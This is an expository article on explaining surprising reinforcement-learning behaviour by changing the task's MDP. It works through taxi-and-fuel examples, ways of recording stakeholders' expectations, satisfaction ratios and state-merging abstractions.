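# Explaining why a reinforcement learning agent does not act as expected by changing the model of its task

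## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Trained agents often do things that their users, operators or owners did not expect. Many agents choose their actions with a neural network, and people cannot read the reason for a choice directly from the network's weights. One family of explanation methods works with the formal description of the task instead of examining the network. These methods look for a small change to that description under which the agent would have done what the person expected. The change shows what the person did not know or had wrong.

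Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, illustrate the idea with a taxi that moves on a grid with walls and must pick up a passenger and drop her at her destination. Each action carries a small penalty, and the delivery earns a large reward. A person watching knows what the taxi can do and how it earns rewards, and expects it to head for the passenger, but it drives somewhere else. To find out why, an explaining program first changes the task so that the taxi can pass through walls, and retrains it. The taxi still drives away from the passenger, so not knowing about the walls does not explain the person's surprise. The program then removes the rule that the taxi needs fuel to move. After retraining, the taxi goes directly to the passenger. It had been on its way to the gas station, and the person probably did not know that it needed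 fuel.

### The Markov decision process

The formal description of the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Finkelstein and colleagues write it as a tuple $\langle S, s_0, A, R, P, \gamma \rangle$ with these parts:

- $S$ is a finite set of states. A state of the taxi task records where the taxi and the passenger are, where she wants to go and how much fuel is left.
- $s_0$ is the state in which the task starts.
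- $A$ is a finite set of actions: moving in four directions, picking up, dropping off, refuelling.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that transition.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Below 1, it makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If fuel affects what happens next, the state must include the fuel level.

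A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. A partial policy covers only some of the states. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later ones discounted: $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$ An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Writing $V^*(s)$ for the best expected return available from state $s$, the Bellman optimality equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

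$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that reaches this maximum. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, point out that one task can have many optimal policies, so an agent can surprise someone merely by following a different optimal policy from the one they expected.

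A single rule can change which action is best. Suppose the taxi stands on a straight street with fuel for five moves. The station is two cells to its left, the passenger is three cells to its right, and her destination is four cells beyond her. Each action gives a reward of −1, the delivery adds 20, a full tank is enough for the trip, and $\gamma$ is 1. If the taxi collects the passenger first, it runs out of fuel before it can reach either the destination or the station. Going left to refuel and then making the delivery takes 14 actions, for a return of 6. Starting to the right and turning back after one cell takes 16 actions, for a return of 4, so the best first move is left. Without the fuel rule, the direct trip takes 9 actions and returns 11, while starting to the left returns 9, so the best first move is right, as the person expected.

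### Agents that keep no model

Few trained agents contain anything like the tuple above. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the usual distinction.

That paper counts an agent as model-based if it has or learns $P$ and $R$ and uses them to predict future states and rewards. A model-free agent instead learns a policy directly from experience.

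Q-learning, a common model-free method, shows what goes missing. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the state it reached and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. On the straight street, a well-trained agent learns a value of 6 for "left" and 4 for "right" in the starting state. These two values are enough for it to drive well, but a reader can't tell from them that fuel is the reason for the difference. A network trained to approximate them is no easier to interpret.

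The task has a structure whether or not the agent stores it. Whoever built the environment usually specified the state features and the actions, and Finkelstein and colleagues assume only that these are known. The transition probabilities and rewards may be unknown at the start. The explainer can alter the environment, run the same learning algorithm in it and watch what the new policy does. In an early version of the work, *Reinforcement Learning Explainability via Model Transforms (Student Abstract)*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues tried this with three learning algorithms that do not need a model of the environment. On the taxi task, their exhaustive search found changes that produced the expected policy in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the algorithm. The result concerns what training produces in a given task, and studying the computation inside the network requires another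 tool.

### Features, preconditions and effects

Most of the useful changes to an MDP need a factored description, in which a state is an assignment of values to a set of features, such as the taxi's position or its fuel level. One long table of states would be a poor basis for an explanation. Factored descriptions are also compact, since twenty true-or-false features are enough to distinguish just over a million states.

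Actions get the same treatment. A precondition is something that must hold for an action to work, and an effect is something the action changes. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, use a standard form from automated planning, where a state $s$ is the set of facts true in it. An action is available if all its preconditions are in $s$. Each possible effect has a probability, a cost, a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and the state that follows is

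$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}) \cup \text{add}$$

For instance, picking up the passenger has the precondition that she and the taxi are in the same cell. The action deletes the fact that she is waiting there and adds the fact that she is in the taxi. Moving requires fuel and no wall in the way.

This notation matters because a person can read and understand a change written in it. A five-by-five grid with five possible places for the passenger and four destinations has 500 states with an empty tank. There are four moves to consider in each, so removing the fuel rule from a plain table could mean editing up to 2,000 entries. In the factored description, it means deleting one precondition of "move". Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati argue that people find factored descriptions easier to follow partly because these match how people ordinarily think about actions. They also note that any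 MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a description, though the person may not recognise its features.

### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map is a more familiar way to explain a neural network. It is a heat map over the agent's input image that marks the pixels that most affected its choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes several ways to make one. A common method blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures how much its output changes, then repeats this across the image. Other methods trace the output back through the network's gradients, or use attention modules that weight parts of the input.

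Suppose the taxi's screen has a fuel gauge and the map highlights it. The stakeholder learns that the gauge influenced the choice, but not how. The taxi may need fuel to move, it may earn a bonus for a full tank, or the network may have learned an accidental correlation in training. The same highlight would be consistent with all three explanations. The map can't express the fuel rule because it only highlights parts of the current image, while the rule describes what happens when a taxi with an empty tank tries to move.

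Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, ran an experiment close to this case. Graduate students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, in which the box would not move until the player had turned on a switch. Whenever a player tried an action whose precondition did not hold, the game showed an explanation and started over. One group saw the missing precondition in words. The other saw a saliency map, which highlighted the switch every time, and was told that the map marked what an AI agent would focus on. The 23 players who got the precondition finished in about 44 seconds on average, against about 134 seconds for the 25 who got the map. They also needed fewer steps, 36 against 53.

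The comparison is a little uneven, since one group in effect received the rule and the other had to guess it. That difference matters in practice, though, because seeing where to look did not give people the rule quickly. The test covered only one small puzzle, and the players were learning a game themselves rather than trying to understand an agent that had surprised them. A saliency map may still be better for a developer who suspects that a network is attending to the wrong part of the screen.

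### Who is involved, and why expectations fail

Three roles recur in this work. The agent acts, and its learning algorithm tries to maximise reward. The stakeholder, also called the "observer", "user" or "human" in some papers, is the person who expected the agent to act differently. The explainer, a person or a program, looks for the explanation using the description of the environment, the stakeholder's expectation and a set of possible changes to try. Finkelstein and colleagues treat the explainer and the agent as separate roles but allow one system to fill both. They call the difference between the stakeholder's expectation and the agent's behaviour the anticipation gap.

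The stakeholder in the taxi example was missing a fact about the task. Stakeholders can also believe in a constraint that does not exist, or assume that an action always works when it sometimes fails. In all these cases, their understanding of the task differs from the actual task, and correcting it is a natural way to explain the agent's behavior.

A stakeholder can also have every fact and still not see what follows from them. The taxi's owner may know the fuel rule and the reading on the gauge but not have added up the distances. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati call this an inferential capability gap. Their example is a robot chef that reports it cannot bake a cake. Giving someone the robot's full model, with all its motion constraints and chances of slipping, would hardly help. A much simpler model, in which mixing the batter requires a whisk and there is none, is enough to show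 the problem. In such cases the explainer has to simplify the problem enough for the person to reason about it.

Sometimes the stakeholder is right to object. Training may have stopped at a poor policy, so the agent does badly even by its own reward. Or the reward may be wrong. If the owner had added a bonus for every visit to the station, a taxi with a full tank might drive there too, and the sensible response would be to fix the bonus rather than educate the owner.

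Mechergui and Sreedharan define a misspecified reward, roughly, as one that looks right to the person who wrote it but for which some policy that is optimal for the agent violates one of that person's expectations. They trace such faults to wrong beliefs about the agent and to limits on what people can work out. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward that the supervisor believes will lead to safety therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. A reward that worked would look wrong to the supervisor, so adjusting the reward can't resolve the problem while the supervisor holds the mistaken belief.

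Finding a change that makes the agent behave as expected does not by itself show which of these applies. Removing the fuel rule would send the taxi straight to the passenger whether its owner had never heard of the rule or had only misjudged the distance.

### Where the method sits among others

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers for the survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, and sorted them by what they explain and how. They explain an agent's whole policy (176 works), a single choice of action (90) or a particular sequence of actions (13). Saliency maps count as explanations of single actions. The work of Finkelstein and colleagues is among the explanations of policies, in a group of 49 that Saulières calls "human-readable MDP". In 33 of those works, including theirs, the MDP is understandable by design, while the rest build a readable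 substitute for an opaque one.

The label fits in that the method needs readable features and actions to begin with. However, of the 20 works in its immediate subgroup, 14 make only the reward function readable, and 11 did not have explanation as their main aim. Finkelstein and colleagues instead take a readable model and alter it until the agent's behaviour matches a stated expectation. This is close to explainable planning, which Saulières treats as a related field that reinforcement learning researchers should study more. One method in that field searches for the fewest corrections to a person's model that would make the agent's plan optimal in that model too.

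Saulières also found that 55 of the 238 works directly within explainable reinforcement learning had tested their explanations on people. In the student abstract, Finkelstein and colleagues assumed that pointing to parts of the factored model could make a meaningful explanation, and they listed testing this assumption with human users as a next step.

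## Recording what the stakeholder expected

To search for a changed MDP in which the agent acts as expected, an explainer needs the expectation recorded in a form that a program can compare with a policy. "I thought it would go to the passenger" is not precise enough, because it doesn't specify which states the expectation covers or whether a detour on the way would violate it.

### The corridor taxi

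A small task makes the choices concrete. Take a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The station is in cell 0, the taxi starts in cell 1, and the passenger waits in cell 3 and wants to go to cell 5. The taxi has 2 units of fuel, and its tank holds 6. Each move needs one unit and uses it up. The actions are left, right, pick up, drop off and refuel. Every action costs 1, even one that fails because its precondition does not hold. The delivery pays 20, $\gamma$ is 1, and an episode ends with the delivery or after 20 steps. (Strictly, the state must then include the number of steps taken, but this number does not affect any of the comparisons below.)

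The stakeholder does not know about fuel and expects "right" in the starting state. Under the best policy, the taxi goes left, refuels, drives three cells to the right, picks up the passenger, drives two more cells and drops her off. That takes 9 actions, for a return of 20 − 9 = 11. If the taxi goes right first, it is in cell 2 with one unit of fuel, and the station is two cells behind it. It can still reach the passenger, but then it is stranded and loses 1 per step until the episode ends, for a return of −20.

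### From a complaint to a statement

People rarely state an expectation as a state and an action. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from an automated planner in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90 per cent were about why the plan did one thing rather than another, but the alternative, which researchers call the foil, was often vague. Only 35 questions were about why the plan used one action rather than another in a given state, a form that translates directly into a state and an expected action. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan at all. For example, "Why did the taxi go to the station?" rules out an action without specifying what the taxi should have done. The participants knew the planner's model well, so the proportions may differ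 for people facing a learned agent.

Free text can also be too vague for a program to check. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that finds video clips in which an agent's behaviour matches a user's description. In pilot studies, participants could describe behaviour in their own words. For Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, one participant wrote "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." A program can't check this unless someone specifies how long the frog must wait. Participants also couldn't describe behaviour in terms of raw states, which in the driving task were tables of positions and speeds.

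The final version gave users menus of true-or-false statements chosen by a domain expert, such as "in lane 1" or "behind a car". Users picked statements to describe the start and end of the clip, and a constraint on what happened in between. An earlier template expressed "the frog crosses the river without turning back" as a start before the river, an end above it and a ban on the action "down". In the corridor example, the same template would record that the taxi is expected to start in cell 1, end with the passenger on board, and not refuel in between.

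Menus are risky when the purpose is to find out what someone doesn't know, because a stakeholder who sees "fuel is low" among the options may work out the explanation before recording what they expected. It is safer to begin with features the stakeholder has already mentioned. Some shared vocabulary is unavoidable, though, and Krarup and colleagues require the person and the planner to use the same names for actions, objects and facts.

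A simpler approach is to ask the stakeholder what they expect before the agent acts, so that hindsight doesn't affect the answer. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests in which people choose the agent's next action, or its goal, from a list. The tests are meant to measure whether an explanation has helped, but an explainer can ask the same question of a stakeholder who has had no explanation.

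If the agent has already acted, the explainer can ask the stakeholder which action first surprised them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns agents built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, argues that someone who asks "why X and not F?" already implies that X was the earliest unexpected action. In the corridor, the first surprising action is the agent's first move.

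### How much to write down

The same surprise can go into the record in several forms, and some of them lose it.

| Form | Version for the corridor | Does the refuelling trip violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| One action | "Right" in the starting state | Yes |
| Plan | Right, right, pick up, right, right, drop off | Yes, at the first step |
| Order of tasks | Pick up the passenger, later drop her off | No |
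| Partial policy | An action for each state on the direct route | Yes, in the starting state |
| Set of acceptable policies | Any policy that delivers her without entering cell 0 | Yes |

A single expected action is the smallest partial policy, covering one state. A plan specifies more, but it is a fixed sequence of actions. If the taxi could skid and stay where it was, the plan would not specify what to do after a skid, but a partial policy could.

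Orders of tasks are useful when many agents act together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, point out that the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so asking a user for states and actions is tedious at best. Their users instead ask questions such as why two robots don't clear an obstacle before one of them fights a fire alone. A program translates the expected order, task $\tau_1$ and later task $\tau_2$, into a formula of temporal logic:

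$$P_{>0}\,[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond \tau_2)]$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and $P_{>0}$ means "with a probability above zero". A policy passes if at least one possible run completes the tasks in this order, and tasks that the stakeholder didn't mention can come at any point, so the refuelling taxi passes in the table. To make it fail, the stakeholder would have to add that no refuelling comes first.

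At the other extreme, a single policy can be too strict. On an open grid, a taxi may reach a passenger to the north-east by going north first or east first, and few stakeholders would object to either. A permissive policy allows several actions in a state, so it could record both routes. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses permissive policies for another purpose. Finkelstein and colleagues note that their definitions extend easily to a set of anticipated policies.

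Mechergui and Sreedharan describe such sets through limits on how often the agent visits certain states. Each element of an expectation is a triple $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k \rangle$, where $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is a relation such as "=" or ">", and $k$ is a number from 0 to 1. A policy satisfies the element if its total frequency of visits to $S_e$, with later visits discounted, stands in that relation to $k$. They assume only that the notation can capture what people want, not that people have such numbers in mind.

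"Never go to the station" is recorded in three parts: the set of states with the taxi in cell 0, the relation "=", and the frequency 0. But a taxi that drives right and runs out of fuel also satisfies this, so the record needs a second element giving the delivery a frequency above 0. In the corridor, no policy satisfies both elements, because the delivery takes four moves and the taxi has fuel for two. The explainer can conclude that more training will not produce what the stakeholder expected as long as the fuel rule holds.

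Krarup and colleagues instead treat an expectation of this kind as a condition on plans. They add it to the planning problem and solve the problem again, so that the person can compare the new plan with the old one. If the corridor taxi must avoid the station, its best return falls from 11 to −20. The comparison shows how much return the taxi would lose by following the stakeholder's preference, but it doesn't show that the fuel rule is the reason.

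The best record for the search described by Finkelstein and colleagues is usually the weakest statement that the stakeholder stands by and the agent violates. Each further detail adds a condition that a changed model has to meet, even if the stakeholder doesn't care about that detail.

### Explaining a policy or explaining what happened

A stakeholder who watched the taxi turn left has seen one action in one state, but the taxi's policy also covers hundreds of states the stakeholder has not seen. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) argue that explaining the policy is a different task from explaining the observed behaviour. Earlier work on explaining plans had mostly treated the two as one.

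Their example is a warehouse robot that slips with probability 0.25 in some cells. Explaining its policy means justifying what it does after every possible slip. To explain a run in which it never slipped, the explainer can leave slipping out. Their definitions ask whether the stakeholder's own model, once corrected, would account for what the robot does. A policy is explained if it is optimal in the corrected model. For behaviour, the condition is weaker. Every observed run $\tau$ must have some optimal policy $\pi$ of the corrected model $M$ that could plausibly have produced it:

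$$P_{M}(\tau \mid \pi) > \delta$$

The small threshold $\delta$ is there because unlikely events surprise people even when they are possible. It also means that some runs have no complete explanation. For example, the probability that the robot slips three times in a row is 1 in 64, or about 0.016. If $\delta$ is 0.02, even a correct model would fail the test on that run, because the robot was just unlucky.

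Sreedharan and colleagues recommend explaining the policy when a person and a system are deciding together what to do, as in decision support, and explaining behaviour when someone is watching an agent act. A company considering whether to put the taxi into service needs an explanation of the policy, because the rare states may be the dangerous ones. The puzzled owner of the corridor taxi needs only an explanation of its behaviour.

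People can often point to a surprising step without knowing what the agent should have done, so the same researchers asked 45 online workers only to label each step of the warehouse robot's runs as understandable or not. Seven marked nothing in the first run, and the researchers discarded their answers. Some people seem either to have no expectations to record or to pay too little attention to notice when the agent does something they didn't expect.

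A marked step is also weak evidence of what the stakeholder misunderstood. Suppose an employee misreads a box's label and expects the robot to take the box for inspection. The employee will mark the robot's ordinary trip to the drop-off point as strange, but facts about the drop-off point won't correct the misreading.

### The formal problem

Finkelstein and colleagues bring these pieces together in a tuple $\langle M, \mathcal{A}, \tilde{\pi}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$:

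- $M$ is an MDP that describes the environment, perhaps inaccurately.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent, treated as a function that takes an MDP and returns a policy. In practice it is a learning algorithm.
- $\tilde{\pi}$ is the anticipated policy, which may cover only some states.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is a finite set of transforms, each of which turns one MDP into another.

Because $\mathcal{A}$ is a learning algorithm, the explanation depends on the policy this agent would learn in the changed task, which may not be the best possible one. If the algorithm learns badly in the original task, it may learn badly in the changed one too.

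A transform can merge or rename states and actions, so the explainer needs a way to compare policies across two MDPs. A state mapping $\phi$ sends each original state to its counterpart in the changed MDP, and an action mapping $\psi$ does the same for actions. Write $\mathbb{S}(\pi)$ for the states that a policy $\pi$ covers. The agent's policy $\pi'$ in the changed MDP satisfies the anticipated policy, written $\pi' \models \tilde{\pi}$, if for every $s \in \mathbb{S}(\tilde{\pi})$

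$$\phi(s) \in \mathbb{S}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \psi(\tilde{\pi}(s)) = \pi'(\phi(s))$$

One possible transform removes both the fuel rule and the fuel gauge from the corridor. Then $\phi$ maps "cell 1 with fuel 2" to "cell 1", and $\psi$ leaves the actions unchanged. The direct trip now takes 6 actions and returns 14, while starting to the left returns 12. An agent that learns the best policy therefore goes right, as the stakeholder expected.

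The mappings can also produce a match that explains nothing. Suppose a transform merges "left" and "right" into a single action, "move". The anticipated "right" becomes "move", which matches the agent's action whether the taxi drives left or right. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that for any two policies there are mappings under which one satisfies the other. The method therefore depends on someone supplying transforms that mean something to the stakeholder.

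Among the sequences of transforms $\vec{T}$ that work, the explainer wants one that changes the task least:

$$\min_{\vec{T}} \; d\bigl(M, \vec{T}(M)\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{A}\bigl(\vec{T}(M)\bigr) \models \tilde{\pi}$$

Here $d$ is a distance between MDPs, which in the paper's experiments was the number of single changes.

The researchers in those experiments used a planner, rather than people, to produce the expectations. They assumed an observer who was unaware of certain features of the task, such as the fuel constraint, and computed what would be optimal without them. Expectations made this way are consistent and exactly specified, and each is known to result from a missing feature. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method handles the vaguer expectations that people report.

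### Partial agreement and ties

Full satisfaction is all or nothing. To measure partial success, Finkelstein and colleagues use the satisfaction ratio, the share of states covered by the anticipated policy in which the agent's action agrees with it:

$$\frac{\bigl|\{s \in \mathbb{S}(\tilde{\pi}) : \phi(s) \in \mathbb{S}(\pi'),\ \psi(\tilde{\pi}(s)) = \pi'(\phi(s))\}\bigr|}{|\mathbb{S}(\tilde{\pi})|}$$

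A figure caption in the same paper instead uses the name for the share of test cases in which the search found a satisfying policy, so readers comparing results should check which meaning applies.

If the only expectation is "right" in the starting state, the ratio for the unchanged corridor is 0. If the explainer asks what should happen next, the stakeholder might answer "right again from cell 2, then pick her up in cell 3". A stakeholder who has never heard of fuel would think of cell 2 as one situation, but the MDP has seven states for it, even counting only those where the passenger is still waiting, because the fuel level can be anything from 0 to 6. The natural states to record are those on the direct route, where the taxi reaches cell 2 with fuel 1 and cell 3 with fuel 0.

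| State | Expected action | Best action in the original MDP | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, fuel 2 | Right | Left | No |
| Cell 2, fuel 1 | Right | All tie, at −19 | Depends on the tie |
| Cell 3, fuel 0 | Pick up | All tie, at −18 | Depends on the tie |

In the last two states the taxi is already stranded, and nothing it does affects its return. An optimal agent may do anything there, so the satisfaction ratio can be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Two training runs could give 0 and 2/3 even though the taxi makes the same trip from the starting state in both. A search that ranks changes by this ratio might then favour an irrelevant change because retraining broke the ties differently.

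Stochastic policies, which give each action a probability, make this harder to notice. Finkelstein and colleagues say that their definition suits such policies only if a rule picks a single action, such as the most probable one. If a policy gives "right" a probability of 0.21 and each of the other four actions slightly less, picking the most probable action counts as full agreement with an expectation of "right". A policy that chose evenly among the five actions in both stranded states would have an expected ratio of only 2/15, or about 0.13.

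Comparing the values of actions gives a steadier result, but there are two ways to do it. In simulations, Sreedharan and colleagues counted an action as inexplicable only if it had a lower value than the best action or led to a state that the person's model ruled out. A similar tolerance here would accept an expected action whenever no other action is better, which fixes the ratio for the unchanged corridor at 2/3. Mechergui and Sreedharan use a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified if even one optimal policy violates the person's expectations. Applied state by state, this definition gives a ratio of 0.

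The tolerant figure is misleading because it counts two thirds of the expectation as met under the original model, even though the taxi never starts the trip. It is better here to leave out the stranded states or to report the starting state separately. For learned values, the explainer also has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, because training rarely makes two estimates exactly equal.

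### Expectations about how the agent learns

Some expectations concern the agent rather than its task. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people six videos of two simulated robots in training, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. After each video, the participants described the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning, giving 816 answers in all.

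*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) re-examined these answers for misunderstandings about learning progress. It found that observers often mistook exploration, in which an agent deliberately tries uncertain actions, for aimlessness or a failure to learn. One wrote, "It didn't learn anything". Observers also overlooked gradual improvement and underestimated how long learning takes. Others thought the robot had its priorities wrong, for example that it cared so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

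A simulation of the cleaning task in the same 2026 paper shows how easily this can happen. The largest corrections to the agent's value estimates came within the first 2,400 steps, before its rewards visibly rose. Anyone judging by success alone would have seen no progress during that time. The researchers propose showing observers a running average of the size of these corrections, but they have not yet tested whether people understand it.

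The exploration rate, the learning rate and the amount of training belong to $\mathcal{A}$, so an MDP doesn't describe them. Every transform in $\mathcal{T}$ changes $M$ and leaves $\mathcal{A}$ unchanged. If a stakeholder expects the cleaning robot to have stopped breaking vases by now, a search might find that removing the vases produces the expected behaviour. The explanation would then be about the vases, which the stakeholder already knew about, when the robot actually needs more training.

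It isn't clear how often such expectations come up in practice. The participants watched robots in training, and the questionnaire asked directly about learning. The paper also illustrates its three patterns with quotations rather than counts.

But a learning algorithm's effects on a policy can outlast training. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), some participants noticed that a game-playing agent seemed afraid of dangers that might never arise. The researchers traced this to SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including exploratory ones. Such an agent gives lower values to risky positions because it sometimes made mistakes in them while exploring, so no rule of the game explains its caution.

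Before changing the MDP, an explainer can check for such causes by switching off exploration, training for longer or trying another algorithm in the original task. If the agent then acts as expected, the stakeholder needs an explanation of the training.

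## Choosing which changes to the model to try

Once the explainer has a recorded expectation and has ruled out faults in training, it needs transforms to try. Finkelstein and colleagues place no limit on what a transform may do, but they take most of theirs from research on automated planning, where programs use them to simplify hard problems. For instance, a planner that ignores fuel finds a rough route quickly and can use it to guide a search of the full problem. The same simplification is also useful to an explainer, because a planner that ignores fuel makes the same mistakes as a person who doesn't know the fuel rule.

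If the agent acts as expected after a change to the model, the stakeholder may believe the task works the way the changed model describes. But other beliefs could lead to the same expectation, so the explainer needs to know exactly what each transform does to the MDP.

### Merging states

Merging states suits a stakeholder who overlooks a feature of the task. The state mapping $\phi$ puts states that differ only in that feature into one group, and each group becomes a single state of the new MDP. A weighting function $w$ gives every original state a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights in each group add up to 1. For a group $\bar s$, the new rewards and transition probabilities are

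$$\bar R(\bar s, a) = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w(s)\, R(s,a)$$

$$\bar P(\bar s' \mid \bar s, a) = \sum_{s \in \bar s}\; \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} w(s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the possible next states. The merged state is therefore a weighted average of its members.

In the corridor, when the taxi is in cell 1 and the passenger is waiting, the fuel can be at any of seven levels, from 0 to 6. Merging these seven states with a weight of 1/7 each gives an MDP in which "right" leads to cell 2 with probability 6/7, because it works at six of the seven levels, and otherwise leaves the taxi where it is. A move therefore takes 7/6 attempts on average. The direct route has four moves, a pick-up and a drop-off, so it takes about 6.7 actions and returns about 13.3. Starting to the left returns about 11.3, so "right" is optimal, as the stakeholder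 expected.

The return depends on how much weight the empty tank gets:

| Weight on the empty tank | Chance that a move works | Return from the direct route | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 | Right |
| 1/7 | 6/7 | About 13.3 | Right |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | About 9.9 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | −20 | All tie |

"Right" is the best action whenever the taxi can move at all. Refuelling changes only the fuel level, which the merged MDP leaves out, so a trip to the station wastes time. If all the weight is on the empty tank, the taxi cannot move, and any agreement with the stakeholder results only from how the agent breaks ties.

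*Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019), a paper on robot grasping and placing, interprets the weight $w(s)$ as the probability that the true state is $s$ when the agent sees only the group. An explainer can similarly use the weights to represent what the stakeholder would guess about the tank. Equal weights are an easy default, but they describe a taxi whose tank is refilled or emptied at random before every move, so one that fails to start may well start a moment later. Hardly anyone thinks of cars like that. A weight of 0 on the empty tank is more realistic for someone who has never considered fuel.

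Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, accepts this kind of distortion as a drawback of merging. The merged model can't reproduce every run of the original but may still lead to good decisions.

To test whether the stakeholder overlooked fuel, the explainer should use the formulas to build the merged MDP and train the agent in that. Simply hiding the fuel gauge from the taxi while it retrains creates a different task, because the tank still runs dry. A taxi that sees only its cell and whether the passenger is aboard must choose one action for cell 1. If it goes right, it runs out of fuel when it reaches the passenger. If it goes left, it arrives at the station, where it must either refuel for ever or drive off without refuelling and stop in cell 1 with an empty tank. Every fixed rule of this kind returns −20. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) point out in *An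 Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in this position faces a partially observable task, in which a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad.

### Which merges preserve optimal behaviour

Most research on merging states asks when it does no harm. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted merges into five types by what the states in a group must have in common. From strictest to loosest, the requirements are:

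- the same rewards, and the same chance of reaching each group, for every action;
- the same value for every action under every policy;
- the same value for every action when the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the main result. Under any of the first four requirements, a policy that is optimal in the merged MDP is also optimal in the original. Requiring only that merged states share a best action does not guarantee this.

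Merging states that share a best action can still lead to a worse policy. Suppose a taxi at a junction can turn onto a north road, with a penalty of 2, or a south road, with a penalty of 1. The best action on either road is to drive on, which earns 20 on the north road and 2 on the south road. Merging the roads with equal weights gives both a value of 11, so the taxi takes the turn with the smaller penalty and ends up with 1 instead of 18. Abel lists this type of merge as having no loss of value because Abel measures the loss of the best policy that the groups can express. That policy, "turn north, then drive on", is still available after the merge, but solving the merged MDP doesn't find it.

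The corridor shows how the requirements differ. If the taxi starts an episode in cell 1 with 1, 2 or 3 units of fuel, its best action is left, for a return of 11. With 4, 5 or 6 units it can make the whole trip, so its best action is right, for a return of 14. The fourth requirement therefore allows two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. The third is stricter. It separates 3 from 1 and 2, because a taxi that goes right with 3 units can still turn back and earn 9, while one with 1 or 2 units is stranded. It also separates 6 from 4 and 5.

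Ignoring fuel altogether merges states where the taxi should go left with states where it should go right. This merge is useful here because it meets none of the five requirements. If the agent is already acting optimally, a merge that preserves optimal behaviour will normally preserve the surprising action too. The explainer needs a merge that makes the agent act as the stakeholder expected, which is worse in the real task.

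Harmless merges can still narrow the search. Abel gives the example of an agent that must walk to the far end of a wide, empty hallway. Its sideways position doesn't affect the best action, so merging all the positions in each row doesn't change the solution. If that agent surprises someone, the person's ignorance of its sideways position can't be the whole reason.

Many merges fall somewhere between harmless and useful. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, showed that merging states that are only roughly alike costs a bounded amount of value. Starre and colleagues cite one such bound. If the states in each group differ by at most $\eta$ in their rewards and in their chances of reaching each group, the loss is at most

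$$\frac{2\eta + 2\gamma(|\bar S| - 1)\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the number of groups. This is often too loose to help an explainer. With ten groups, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound is 18.2, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy in such a task can earn more than 10. Retraining the agent is a better way to find out whether its behaviour changes.

### Merging actions, and mappings that explain nothing

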